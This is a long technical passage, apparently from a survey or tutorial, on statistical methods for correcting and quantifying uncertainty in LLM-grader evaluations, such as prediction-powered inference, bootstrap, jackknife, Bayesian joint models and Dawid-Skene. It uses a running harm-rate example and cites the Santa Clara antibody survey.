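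Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn the same relationship into a planning rule. With plenty of graded outputs, the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction ρ². They calculate ρ² from the grader's sensitivity and specificity and a guess at the true rate, so a developer can use the rule before collecting any labels. In the running example, with 2,000 graded answers, an interval of 10 to 20% requires about 300 human labels with plain PPI and about 140 with PPI++, compared with 700 for error-rate correction and 200 without a grader.

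### The factor-of-two limit

A high ρ² is hard to achieve when the evaluated model is very good. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the grader agrees with the correct labels no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5. Such a grader can at most double the effective number of labels, however many outputs it scores. They also proved that, for yes-or-no verdicts on random samples, no unbiased estimator can beat an optimally weighted PPI++, so switching to another unbiased estimator would not raise this limit.

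The running example meets the condition. The model gives harmless answers 85% of the time, so someone who marked every answer harmless without reading it would agree with people on 85% of answers. The grader agrees with them on only 81.5%. Its labels still carry some information because it catches most of the harmful answers, but it also wrongly flags enough harmless ones to obscure much of that information.

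On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Dorner and colleagues graded models against a strong model's answers instead of the answer key. The best possible gain stayed below two except when the leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 graded MT-Bench, a test of following instructions, the gain was also below two for every model. Using the grader's stated probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the gain. With Llama 3.1 405B as the grader, it slightly exceeded two for a model only 5% less accurate, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5.

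These experiments used models that are now old, but newer graders do not remove the limit, because it depends on the grader's accuracy relative to the evaluated model's. If both improve together, the limit still applies. It also applies easily in safety testing, because when a model behaves well 99% of the time, the grader has to be right on more than 99% of answers before the limit stops applying.

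The limit does not apply when judging is much easier than doing the task. Suppose a model scores 40% on a difficult exam and a grader with the answer key marks 95% of both right and wrong answers correctly. Then ρ² is about 0.8, and the grader could multiply the effective number of labels by five. Dorner and colleagues also extended the result to graders that make fewer mistakes than the evaluated model. A grader that makes half as many mistakes as the model could at most quadruple the effective number of labels. Stratified sampling might help a little, but in their experiments on strong models it rarely gained more than a factor of two over stratified human labels alone.

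Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, used PPI++ to measure the quality of a shopping search engine's results, with human labels for 30 queries and model grades for 60,000. With Claude 3 Sonnet as the grader, the standard error fell from 4.45 to 3.50, equivalent to having about 48 labelled queries instead of 30. With Claude 3 Haiku, it fell to 3.86, equivalent to about 40. Grading cost $946 with Sonnet and $79 with Haiku, or about $51 and $8 for each extra label's worth of precision. Much of this spending was unnecessary, since grading 3,000 queries gave almost the same standard error as grading 60,000.

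### When labels are scarce

The guarantee that PPI++ never does worse than human labels alone holds only for large samples. With few human labels, the weight is uncertain. For example, if the grader flags only one of 20 labelled answers, the estimated slope depends almost entirely on that answer. The slope will be close to 1 if a person marked the answer harmful, and zero or below if not.

In *Regression for the Mean*, Eyre and Madras (2024) tested PPI++ on more than 50,000 answers from several language models, which people had marked for whether the model refused the request. They repeatedly drew small human-labelled samples and 1,000 grader-labelled answers, then compared the estimated refusal rates with the true ones. Compared with using the human labels alone, PPI++ reduced the average error by about 30% for some models but increased it by as much as 20% for others.

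They trace the failures to graders whose verdicts vary little. The weight is the covariance between human and grader labels divided by the variance of the grader's verdicts, so when that variance is small, an error in the covariance causes a large error in the weight. In two cases with similar best weights, PPI++ succeeded in the one where the variance was twice as large and failed in the other.

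Their remedy is *ridge regression*, which adds a positive number to the variance in the denominator and so shrinks the weight towards zero. They choose the number by cross-validation on the labelled answers. A second method fits an S-shaped curve from the grader's score to the human label. Where PPI++ had done worse than human labels alone, both methods did about 10% better. The benefit was largest at around 20 labels, and with more labels the ridge version became almost the same as PPI++. Arawjo's software also shrinks the weight when there are few labels.

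Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*, test whether a model's error rate is below a chosen limit without committing to one weight. Their method starts with a range of weights from 0 to 1, works through the human labels one at a time and relies more on the weights that have performed best so far. In a simulation with a true error rate of 10%, it settled on a weight of about 0.9 for a grader that was right 99% of the time, and about 0.5 for one that was right 90% of the time. At 70% accuracy, it gave the grader no weight. Its limit on false approvals holds for any number of labels, but the guarantee that it needs no more human data than the usual method applies only when the evaluator demands a very low risk of error.

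### Choosing a grader by the labels it saves

Evaluators usually choose the grader that agrees with people most often, but that grader does not always save the most human labels. Suppose the developer in the example considers a second grader with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.95. It agrees with people on 88% of answers, compared with 81.5% for the original grader, and its raw score of about 12% is closer to the truth. But its ρ² is 0.25, compared with 0.29 for the original grader, so the original is slightly more useful once PPI++ removes the bias.

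*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) uses this principle to rank automatic measures of translation quality. Its *Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio* is the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences for each pair of translation systems, averaged over all pairs. A ratio of 0.4 means an evaluator could reach the same precision with about 40% fewer human-scored passages.

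PPI++ was tested on six datasets from an annual translation competition, each with 25 to 35 automatic measures. MetricX, a model trained to predict translation quality, narrowed the intervals much more than BLEU, an older measure that counts words and phrases shared with a reference translation. Both gave narrower intervals than human scores alone. Ranking the measures by how many human labels they saved gave a substantially different order from ranking them by how well their average scores for each system matched people's. The order was closer to rankings based on agreement about individual passages. PPI++ needs a measure that predicts which passages people will like, and a measure can rank whole systems correctly while predicting this poorly.

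Evaluators can calculate the saving ratio from the human-scored passages alone, so they can use it to compare graders before scoring a large evaluation set. But choosing a grader this way counts as tuning, so the same labels should not also serve as the validation set.

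## Resampling the grader's validation data as well as the outputs

Each standard error formula so far applies to one estimator of one quantity. A median score, a ratio of two harm rates or a score adjusted by a fitted curve would each need a new derivation. With the *bootstrap*, the evaluator instead draws new data sets at random from the data already collected, calculates the estimate for each one and measures how much the estimates vary. Whether the resulting interval accounts for the grader's error depends on which data the evaluator redraws.

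### The two-stage bootstrap

For the running example, the procedure is:

1. Draw 200 answers from the validation set with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Keep each answer's human label and grader verdict together.
2. Recalculate sensitivity and specificity from those 200 answers. For other corrections, recalculate the weight λ or refit the calibration curve.
3. Draw 2,000 answers from the evaluation set with replacement and recalculate the raw score.
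4. Put the new values into the correction and record the estimated true rate.
5. Repeat this several thousand times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded rates are the ends of the 95% interval.

One draw of the validation data might contain 28 harmful answers, of which the grader flagged 24, and 172 harmless ones, of which it passed 133. If the grader flagged 622 answers in the redrawn evaluation set, the corrected rate would be 13.4%. In another draw, the grader might have flagged 31 of 33 harmful answers and passed 138 of 167 harmless ones. With 601 flags in the evaluation set, the corrected rate would then be 16.6%. Over thousands of draws, the interval runs from about 6% to 23%, close to the 6.8% to 23.2% from the formula.

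The more common bootstrap skips steps 1 and 2. For example, *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) redraws the harmful requests in a safety benchmark but leaves the grader's verdicts as they are. This validly measures how much the score depends on the choice of requests, which is how Zhang describes it, but it does not measure whether people would agree with the verdicts.

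| Data redrawn | Score | Standard error | What the spread measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation set | Raw | 0.010 | How the share of flags varies with the choice of outputs |
| Evaluation set | Corrected | 0.015 | The same variation after correction, with error rates held at 0.9 and 0.8 |
| Validation set | Corrected | 0.039 | How the correction varies with the choice of labelled answers |
| Both | Corrected | 0.042 | Both kinds of variation |

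A paper could report any of the four as a "bootstrap standard error", so Fiedler asks evaluators to state which kinds of randomness an interval covers. Fiedler's intervals come from 10,000 draws that resample the validation and evaluation sets separately.

The draws should copy the way the evaluator collected the labels. If the evaluator decided in advance to label 100 flagged and 100 passed answers, each draw should contain 100 of each and use the same weights as before.

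### Which unit to redraw

The bootstrap assumes that the units it redraws are independent. Answers to the same prompt usually aren't, because a prompt that produces one harmful answer is likely to produce more. The evaluator should therefore redraw prompts, keeping all the answers to each one.

Suppose the 2,000 graded answers were five answers to each of 400 prompts, and verdicts on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the raw score would be 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large, and the standard error of the corrected score would rise from 0.042 to about 0.047. If the labelled answers also came in groups of five, from only 40 prompts, and the grader's mistakes clustered in the same way, the standard error would be about 0.07. Resampling single answers would still give about 0.042 in both cases, because it ignores the correlation between answers to the same prompt.

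If the labelled answers are part of the evaluation set or come from the same prompts, one draw of prompts should supply both sets, because separate draws would treat them as independent. To compare two models on the same questions, the evaluator resamples the questions and keeps both models' answers to each one. The evaluator also keeps repeated grader runs with their prompt, as in the bootstrap Yorke uses.

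### The prediction-powered bootstrap

The correction in step 4 can also be more general. Zrnic (2024), in *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap*, extends PPI to any quantity that an analyst can calculate from labelled data, such as a median, a correlation or a regression coefficient. Each draw gives:

estimate = (result from grader labels on the evaluation set) + (result from human labels on the validation set) − (result from grader labels on the validation set)

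For a median quality score, the evaluator calculates three medians in each draw. The human and grader medians on the validation data must come from the same redrawn answers. If a draw contains unusually good answers, both medians will tend to rise, and most of the rise will cancel out in the difference between them.

For an average, this reproduces plain PPI, so the standard error in the running example is 0.030. Zrnic also describes a weighted version, which multiplies both grader results by λ. A preliminary bootstrap estimates how the three results vary together. The best λ is the covariance of the two validation results divided by the sum of the variances of the two grader results. In the example, λ is 0.38 and the standard error is 0.022, the same as with PPI++, but the method needs no formula specific to yes-or-no labels.

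Zrnic tested the method on fully labeled data sets by hiding most of the labels, repeating this 100 times for each data set. The intervals were as wide as PPI's for the share of galaxies with spiral arms and much narrower for the median activity of a gene. For the correlation between age and income, treating the predictions as real data gave very narrow intervals that never contained the right value, while the prediction-powered bootstrap had close to the intended 90% coverage. Its coverage was slightly too low in a regression of health insurance on income, but Zrnic suggests that using more than 1,000 draws might fix this.

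### Refitting a calibration curve

Graders that give scores on a continuous scale need a calibration curve instead of two error rates. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) fits this curve by *isotonic regression*, which finds the curve that is closest to the labels without ever falling as the grader's score rises. Suppose equal numbers of answers have grader scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80, and their average labels are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9. The average label drops from 0.5 to 0.3 as the score rises from 40 to 60, so the method pools those two groups and gives both 0.4. The curve's average still equals the average label, 0.45. An optional first stage takes account of the answer's length, since graders often favour long answers.

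The curve depends on which answers have labels. To measure this, Landesberg and Narayan use a *jackknife*, which leaves out part of the labelled data at a time:

1. Divide the labels into K groups.
2. Leave out one group, refit the curve on the rest and recalculate the final score.
3. Repeat until each group has been left out once.
4. Add up the squared differences between the K scores and their average, and multiply the sum by (K − 1)/K.

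The result estimates the variance due to calibration, which they add to the ordinary sampling variance.

The same method works on the running example, with error rates in place of a curve. Suppose the evaluator divides the 200 labels into five groups, each with 6 harmful and 34 harmless answers. The groups contain 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9 false flags, and the first three also contain one miss each. Leaving out each group in turn gives corrected rates of 12.1%, 13.9%, 14.8%, 16.6% and 17.5%. The calibration variance is 0.0015, and adding the 0.0002 from the evaluation set gives a standard error of 0.041, close to the formula's 0.042. The match is partly luck, because with only five groups the jackknife's standard error could easily be a third too high or too low.

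Landesberg and Narayan tested their method on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five model configurations, one of them instructed to be unhelpful, with GPT-4.1 nano as the grader. The reference labels came from GPT-5 instead of people, so the experiment shows how well a cheap grader can stand in for a stronger one. Human labels might be harder to predict.

The 95% intervals around the uncalibrated scores never contained the reference value in any of the 50 repetitions. With calibration and the jackknife, average coverage was 85%. Calibration also brought the estimates much closer to the reference values, cutting the typical error from 0.083 to 0.022. But calibrating the score and then treating the curve as exact still gave very poor coverage, as a separate comparison shows:

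| Prompts | Share labelled | Curve treated as exact | Jackknife | Bootstrap with bias correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 28% | 89% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 21% | 75% | 95% |
| 2,500 | 5% | 15% | 70% | 97% |
| 2,500 | 25% | 52% | 85% | 99% |

With 5% of 1,000 prompts labelled, uncertainty about the curve accounted for about 90% of the total variance, similar to the 88% due to the validation set in the running example.

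The jackknife's coverage falls short of 95% because it measures the score's variance but not its bias. The curve partly fits chance features of the labelled answers, which can bias its average over all the answers. The table supports this explanation. In the rows with 5% labelled, coverage falls from 89% to 70% as the number of prompts grows, which we would expect if the interval shrank faster than the bias. A missing variance term alone would leave coverage about the same, because the number of labels grows in proportion to the number of prompts.

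Landesberg and Narayan remove the bias by adding the average gap between the labels and the curve's predictions, predicting each labelled answer with a curve fitted without that answer. This is the PPI correction applied to calibrated scores. They then bootstrap whole prompts and refit the curve in every draw. Coverage was between 93% and 99% in all eight settings. Since they changed the estimate and the interval method together, the table can't show how much each contributed.

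### Changing the grader's run, prompt or model

A second run, a reworded prompt or a different grader model would have produced different verdicts, but the analysis so far has treated the grader's verdicts as fixed.

Repeated runs usually change an average score only slightly, but the change can matter when models have similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, repeated each grading ten times with GPT-4o mini. The 95% intervals for average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, which is small compared with the range across all models but similar to the gap between adjacent models in the ranking. In Yorke's test, three unchanged runs ranked the same model 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28.

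Rewording the prompt can have a much larger effect. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) found that switching to another clear prompt changed about 30% of scores by one point. Zhang wrote twelve grading prompts with the same definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use each to grade six models' answers to 400 harmful requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers marked harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 percentage points. Most of the variation came from surface wording, such as calling the grader a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of a "senior AI safety evaluator". Results varied most for copyright requests, with a range of 39.6 percentage points, probably because people could reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase is harmful.

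For DeepSeek V3, the twelve rates have a standard deviation of 8.8 points. The ordinary standard error for 400 answers is about 2.2 points, so an interval based on a single prompt would leave out most of the uncertainty about the rate another reasonable prompt would give.

The effect of changing the grader model depends heavily on the task. On *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a web-browsing test with reference answers, replacing the original grader with any of three others changed accuracy by at most 0.8 points. Open-ended judgements leave more room for disagreement. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that individual graders were 86% consistent with themselves at a temperature of 1, but that different graders agreed on only 76% of items. Yorke found that replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the score by only 0.18 points but changed the outcome on 38.3% of prompts. Replacing it with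 Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the score by 3.97 points. Rankings may change less than scores. On *TutorCaseBench* (2026), which tests AI tutors, three graders ranked 11 models in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.97.

An evaluator without human labels could include this variation by choosing a grading prompt at random for each bootstrap draw. The interval would show how much the score depends on the prompt's wording, but it would be centred on the prompts' average verdict, which could still be wrong. Zhang had no human labels, so could not tell which of the twelve prompts was most accurate.

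Human labels make the choice of prompt much less important, provided that the grader uses the same prompt on the validation set and the outputs. Suppose a stricter prompt lowered the specificity in the running example from 0.8 to 0.7. The raw score would rise from 30.5% to 39%, but the grader would also produce more false flags on the validation set, so the corrected rate would still be about 15%. The evaluator can then choose one prompt and spend the remaining budget on labels.

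If a grader judges each of 2,000 answers five times, the bootstrap shouldn't treat the 10,000 verdicts as independent outputs. Fiedler averaged five runs for each question and then resampled the questions. The number of runs can differ between the validation data and the evaluated outputs when verdicts are averaged, because it doesn't change the expected value, but it can't differ when they are combined by majority vote. If a grader wrongly flags a harmless answer in 30% of calls, a majority of five independent calls will flag it only 16% of the time, so error rates measured on single calls would be wrong for majority votes.

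### Filling in the missing human labels

*Multiple imputation*, which statisticians developed for surveys with unanswered questions, treats uncollected human labels as missing data. The evaluator fills them in several times, with different plausible values each time.

In the running example, people marked 44% of flagged answers and 2% of passed ones as harmful. The evaluator first redraws the validation set and recalculates those two percentages, or draws them from a Bayesian posterior. Suppose they come out at 50% and 3%. Each of the 610 flagged answers in the evaluation set then receives the label "harmful" with a probability of 50%, and each of the 1,390 passed answers with a probability of 3%. Together with the 200 real labels, this makes a complete set of 2,200, from which the evaluator calculates the share of harmful answers and its ordinary variance. After M repetitions, the total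 variance is:

average ordinary variance + (1 + 1/M) × variance between the M results

Here the ordinary standard error is about 0.008 and the results vary by about 0.020 between repetitions, so the total standard error is about 0.022. This matches the standard error from PPI++ because both methods use the same information. Both also need the validation set to be a random sample of the answers under study. Multiple imputation has the advantage that other analysts can use the completed data sets with ordinary software.

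Redrawing the percentages is essential. If the evaluator kept them at 44% and 2% and only repeated the random labelling, the total standard error would be about 0.010, less than half the right value.

The imputed labels have to vary as human labels might, given what the grader decided. Running the grader 20 times and using its verdicts as the imputations doesn't achieve this, because repeated runs show only how the grader's decisions vary. Even if a tenth of the verdicts in the running example were coin tosses, the raw score would typically move by only about 0.4 points between runs, while remaining 15.5 points too high on average. A grader that mistakes medical advice for harm will probably do so in every run. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore scores each response three times to measure consistency, but checks agreement with people separately.

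The most consistent graders may not be the most accurate. In Yorke's experiment, graders prompted to give a verdict without reasoning changed the outcome on only 2% to 7% of prompts between runs, compared with 18% to 21% for graders prompted to reason first. The verdict-only scores were also about four points lower. A standard error based on repeated runs would have made the verdict-only graders look better without showing which scores were closer to human judgement.

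### Where resampling fails

Arawjo strongly advises against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. In simulations, the intervals were too narrow in almost every case, and on paired yes-or-no data none of the bootstrap methods reached the intended coverage even with 100 items. A smoothed version, which adds a little random noise to each draw, did better on numeric scores, but its intervals became too wide as samples grew.

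This problem usually arises in the validation set, whose total size can be misleading. The running example has 200 labels, but the grader missed only three harmful answers. About 5% of draws will contain none of those three and give an estimated sensitivity of 100%. A validation set with no mistakes is worse, because every draw will also have none. For the earlier set of 30 correctly graded answers, the two-stage bootstrap would give much the same overconfident interval as the plain formula. The Lang–Reiczigel interval is the better choice for a simple corrected rate with few labels.

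A J close to zero causes the opposite problem. When J is as low as Fiedler's estimate for Mistral Large grading Gemma 3's biology answers, about one draw in nine has a negative J. In other draws, the correction divides by a number close to zero, which is why the corrected interval for those answers was so wide. PPI++ does not divide by J, and its interval for the same answers, from 0.72 to 0.89, contained the true accuracy of 0.766.

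Resampling can't reveal a kind of error that the validation set doesn't contain. When Fiedler corrected Gemma 3's biology score with error rates measured on Qwen 2.5's answers, the interval ran from 0 to 0.44. It missed the true accuracy by a wide margin, even though the procedure resampled both data sets, because all the validation data came from Qwen 2.5's answers instead of Gemma 3's.

Landesberg and Narayan found a similar failure with the deliberately unhelpful model. A curve fitted to ordinary answers overestimated that model's quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores outside the range of the labelled answers are especially risky, because an isotonic curve stays flat beyond its last labelled point. Landesberg and Narayan recommend labelling about 50 to 200 answers from each new model and testing whether the average gap between label and prediction is zero. If it isn't, the evaluator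 should refit the curve on that model's answers or decline to report an absolute score. Errors can still cancel out in the average, for example when the curve overrates long answers and underrates short ones, so an evaluator who wants separate scores for those groups has to test each one.

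## Estimating the grader's errors and the model's behaviour together

Error-rate correction first estimates the grader's sensitivity and specificity from the human labels, then uses them to adjust the raw score. A *joint model* estimates the true rate, sensitivity and specificity together by finding the values that best fit all the data. For a single yes-or-no score, it is no more precise than PPI++, but an evaluator can extend it to use prior knowledge about the grader, or to handle several graders or groups of related answers.

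### The joint likelihood

A *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data, given particular values of the unknowns. Chen and colleagues write a single likelihood that covers both data sets, with θ, q0 and q1 as the unknowns. Each validation answer belongs to one of four groups, and each evaluation answer belongs to one of two.

| Kind of answer | Number in the running example | Probability |
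|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 27 | θq1 |
| Harmful, passed | 3 | θ(1 − q1) |
| Harmless, flagged | 34 | (1 − θ)(1 − q0) |
| Harmless, passed | 136 | (1 − θ)q0 |
| No human label, flagged | 610 | p = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0) |
| No human label, passed | 1,390 | 1 − p |

Multiplying each count by the logarithm of its probability and adding the results gives the log-likelihood:

ℓ(θ, q0, q1) = 27 log(θq1) + 3 log(θ(1 − q1)) + 34 log((1 − θ)(1 − q0)) + 136 log((1 − θ)q0) + 610 log p + 1,390 log(1 − p)

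The joint estimates are the three values that maximise this sum. Here they are the same as before (0.15, 0.8 and 0.9) because the grader happened to flag 30.5% of the answers in both sets.

The two approaches give different answers when the shares differ. Suppose the grader had flagged 660 of the 2,000 evaluation answers, or 33%. The two-step correction keeps the sensitivity at 0.9 and the specificity at 0.8, so all the extra flags raise its estimate of harm, which becomes 18.6%. The joint estimate is 16.0%, with a sensitivity of 0.91 and a specificity of 0.78. People found harm in only 15% of a random sample, and the specificity is uncertain by about 3 percentage points because it is estimated from 170 harmless answers. A slightly lower specificity is therefore a better explanation for most of the extra flags.

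The joint estimate is more precise than the two-step correction because, like PPI++, it also uses the labels as direct evidence about the rate of harm. Chen and colleagues proved that in large samples the joint estimate has the same variance as PPI++ with the best weight, so its standard error in the running example is again 0.022 instead of 0.042. In their simulations, the joint intervals were slightly wider than those from PPI++, but their coverage was closer to the intended 90%.

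### Adding priors

In the Bayesian version, the evaluator gives each unknown a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. Multiplying the priors by the likelihood gives the *posterior*, which describes which values are plausible afterwards. With uniform priors from 0 to 1 on all three unknowns, the running example has a posterior mean of about 15% and a 95% credible interval from about 11% to 20%.

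This result depends on the human-labelled answers being a random sample from the same test. If the labels came from elsewhere, the evaluator should use only the grader's accuracy on harmful and harmless answers (27 of 30 and 136 of 170 correct) and ignore the fact that 30 of the 200 labelled answers were harmful. The interval then runs from roughly 6% to 23%, much like the Lang–Reiczigel interval.

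A prior can also include earlier evidence about the grader. Suppose previous projects had checked the grader on 1,000 harmless answers and found a specificity of 0.80. Adding that evidence would reduce the standard error from 0.022 to about 0.017. But if the earlier answers had been easier to grade, with a specificity of 0.85, the estimate would rise to about 18% and its standard error would still shrink. An evaluator who doubts that old results apply should give them less weight, for example by counting the 1,000 answers as 100.

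Hofer, Maynez and colleagues (2024) apply the same approach to PPI in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference*, without fitting a full joint model. They find a posterior for each quantity in the estimate, draw 10,000 values from each, combine the draws and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For ordinary PPI, these intervals are virtually identical to the classical ones. Like the bootstrap, the approach is most useful for new estimators that have no variance formula.

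One of the designs by Hofer and colleagues, the *chain rule estimate*, suits graders that give a few distinct verdicts. It is a Bayesian version of the earlier calculation, which weights the rates of harm among flagged and passed answers by the size of each group. In the running example it gives an interval from 11% to 20%, the same as the joint model. Hofer and colleagues report that chain rule estimates improve substantially on plain PPI for such graders.

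### The Santa Clara antibody survey

In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the coronavirus, and 50 tested positive. After adjusting for the sample's demographics, they reported that 2.5% to 4.2% of the county had been infected. That implied 50 to 85 times as many infections as confirmed cases, and a fatality rate of 0.12% to 0.2%, well below the 0.5% to 1% estimated elsewhere.

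The test had given a negative result for 399 of 401 samples known to be negative, a specificity of 99.5%. But 2 errors in 401 are also consistent with a true specificity of 98.5%. At that rate, the test would produce about 50 false positives among 3,330 uninfected people, so every positive result in the survey could have been false.

Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, refitted the data with uniform priors on the infection rate, sensitivity and specificity. They found that the original researchers had misapplied the delta method when including uncertainty about the test. The table shows the interval under each way of treating the test's errors, without the demographic adjustment.

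| Treatment of the test's errors | 95% interval for the infection rate |
|---|---|
| Specificity of 99.5% and sensitivity of 80% treated as exact | 0.7% to 1.8% |
| Both estimated, and assumed constant | 0% to 1.8% |
| Both vary between studies, weak prior on the variation | 0% to 16% |
| Both vary between studies, stronger prior on the variation | 0.1% to 2.1% |

The survey appears to prove that the virus had spread if we go by the first row, but not if we go by the second. Gelman and Carpenter concluded only that the data were too weak to support the published claims about infections and deaths, not that nobody had been infected. *Building up to a hierarchical model* (Gelman and Vehtari, 2022) refitted the second model and got a range of 0.1% to 1.9%, so whether the lower end is exactly zero means little. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) used a method without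 priors and also found an infection rate of zero plausible.

The last two rows use a *hierarchical model*. A revised version of the survey drew on 13 studies of specificity and 3 of sensitivity, whose results differed. One study found no false positives in 1,102 samples, while another found 2 in 52. Pooling the studies assumes that the test works equally well everywhere. The hierarchical model instead gives each study its own error rates, drawn from a common distribution whose centre and spread are estimated. It treats the Santa Clara survey's error rates as a new draw from that distribution.

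Three studies give very little information about how much sensitivity varies. With a weak prior on the spread, the sensitivity at the survey's own site could still be below 10%, so the interval reached 16%. Gelman and Carpenter thought such a poor test implausible and chose a prior under which a new study's sensitivity would probably be between 78% and 87%. They acknowledge that the result depends on this choice. But pooling the studies is an even stronger assumption, because it sets the variation to zero.

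An evaluator who validates a grader on three older models and then uses it on a new one has the same problem. The grader's error rates on the new model might differ as much as they did in Fiedler's biology tests, and three models are too few to show how much these rates vary. Labelling even a modest number of the new model's answers usually helps more than debating which prior to use.

### Limiting the grader's possible error rates

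Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, maximise the same likelihood as Chen and colleagues, but use firm limits on the grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate instead of priors. The limits are the ends of 75% credible intervals calculated from the validation labels, so they tighten as people label more answers.

In the running example, the limits would be about 0.81 to 0.94 for sensitivity and 0.76 to 0.83 for specificity. The joint estimates of 0.9 and 0.8 fall inside them, so the limits don't change the estimates. The limits matter when a chance difference between the two data sets would otherwise push the joint estimates far from what the labels showed.

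This can introduce a small bias, which Shen and colleagues accept in exchange for lower variance. On toxic comments and on answers that people had rated for safety, the limits reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. Grouping the answers by the grader's confidence and fitting each group separately increased the reduction to about 23% on the toxic comments and over 30% on the safety data when labels were scarce. Their experiments measure squared error, so they do not show that ordinary intervals around these estimates would have the right coverage. Their theory also doesn't apply to limits calculated from the same labels as the estimate.

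The theory does cover the extreme case, in which the evaluator fixes both error rates at single values. If those values are exactly right, the standard error in the running example falls from 0.022 to 0.013. But each percentage point of error in the fixed specificity shifts the estimated harm rate by about 0.9 points, so fixing the specificity is better than estimating it only if the chosen value is within about 2 points of the truth. The validation set alone can't guarantee this, because the specificity estimated from it has a standard error of 3 points. With more data of both kinds, the fixed value has to be even closer to the truth, because the extra data reduces the variance but not the bias.

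### Modelling scores, graders and items

Many graders give marks instead of yes-or-no verdicts. In *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute describe a family of Bayesian regressions that estimate how graders behave while comparing the models they grade. The basic version is an *ordered logistic model*. It places each answer on a hidden continuous scale and divides that scale into marks with a series of cutpoints, c:

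log-odds of a mark of j or lower = c_j − φ

φ = β0 + β1(grader) + β2(evaluated model) + β3(grader, evaluated model)

β1 describes how generous a grader is, and β2 describes how well an evaluated model does. The interaction, β3, allows a grader to be more generous to some models, such as those from its own family, than to others. The cutpoints don't have to be evenly spaced, so going from 5 to 6 can be a bigger step than going from 9 to 10.

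When there are several human and automated graders, Dubois and colleagues make the grader effects hierarchical, so that each grader's generosity comes from a distribution for its type, human or automated. The estimate for a grader with only a few marks moves towards the average for its type, while the estimate for a grader with many marks stays close to the value from its own marks. This *partial pooling* prevents a handful of unusual marks from making a grader look much stricter than it is.

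They also add an effect for each question and an interaction between question and grader. In one example, human and automated graders disagreed so much that a standard measure of agreement fell below zero. Adjusting for each grader's average strictness raised the agreement substantially, so most of the disagreement came from a constant difference in strictness, which is much easier to correct than erratic marking.

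All the examples use simulated data, so they show how to interpret the statistical models but not how well those models describe real graders. Dubois and colleagues treat human scores as "a form of ground truth", but in their equations a human is another grader with its own effect, and β0 is an average over human and automated graders. To find out how people would score an AI model, an evaluator has to calculate the prediction for human graders specifically. That prediction still includes any bias the humans share.

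The regression also describes grading errors as shifts in log-odds, so a grader with constant sensitivity and specificity can appear to treat models differently. In a yes-or-no version of the running example, 15% of answers are harmful but the grader marks 30.5% as harmful, an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds. If this increase were the same for every model, a model whose answers were harmful half the time would get a raw score of 71%. A grader with a constant sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.8 would give it 55%, an increase of only 0.20. Fitting both models together would therefore produce a clear interaction, as if the grader were harsher on the first model, even though its sensitivity and specificity were the same for both.

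The institute's open-source package HiBayES includes these models, along with recommended checks and plots. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) designed the framework in *HiBayES* for evaluations with a nested structure, such as repeated attempts at tasks in different domains. Hierarchical effects can apply to items as well as graders, although *Skewed Score* uses ordinary effects for questions. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. On a benchmark for AI agents, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap's.

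### Several graders and no human labels

If several graders judge the same answers, their pattern of agreement can reveal their error rates without any human labels, but only under a strong assumption. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for doing this with doctors' assessments of patients. It treats the correct label as a hidden, or *latent*, class:

1. Guess the correct label of each item, for example by majority vote.
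2. Estimate each grader's error rates as if those guesses were right.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each label for each item, giving more weight to better graders.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Two yes-or-no graders are not enough to estimate the true rate and the graders' errors together. Their verdicts on an answer have four possible combinations, whose shares add up to 1, so the data supply only three independent numbers for five unknowns: the true rate, two sensitivities and two specificities. Three graders supply seven numbers for seven unknowns. Hui and Walter's 1980 solution is to use two graders on two populations with different true rates, which supplies six numbers for six unknowns, provided the graders' error rates are the same in both populations. UC Davis' *Diagnostic Test Se and Sp Estimation* gives an example in which researchers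 look for a parasite in trout with a microscope and a genetic test.

Even then, swapping the labels "harmful" and "harmless" throughout gives an equally good fit. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) chooses the version that agrees better with the majority vote.

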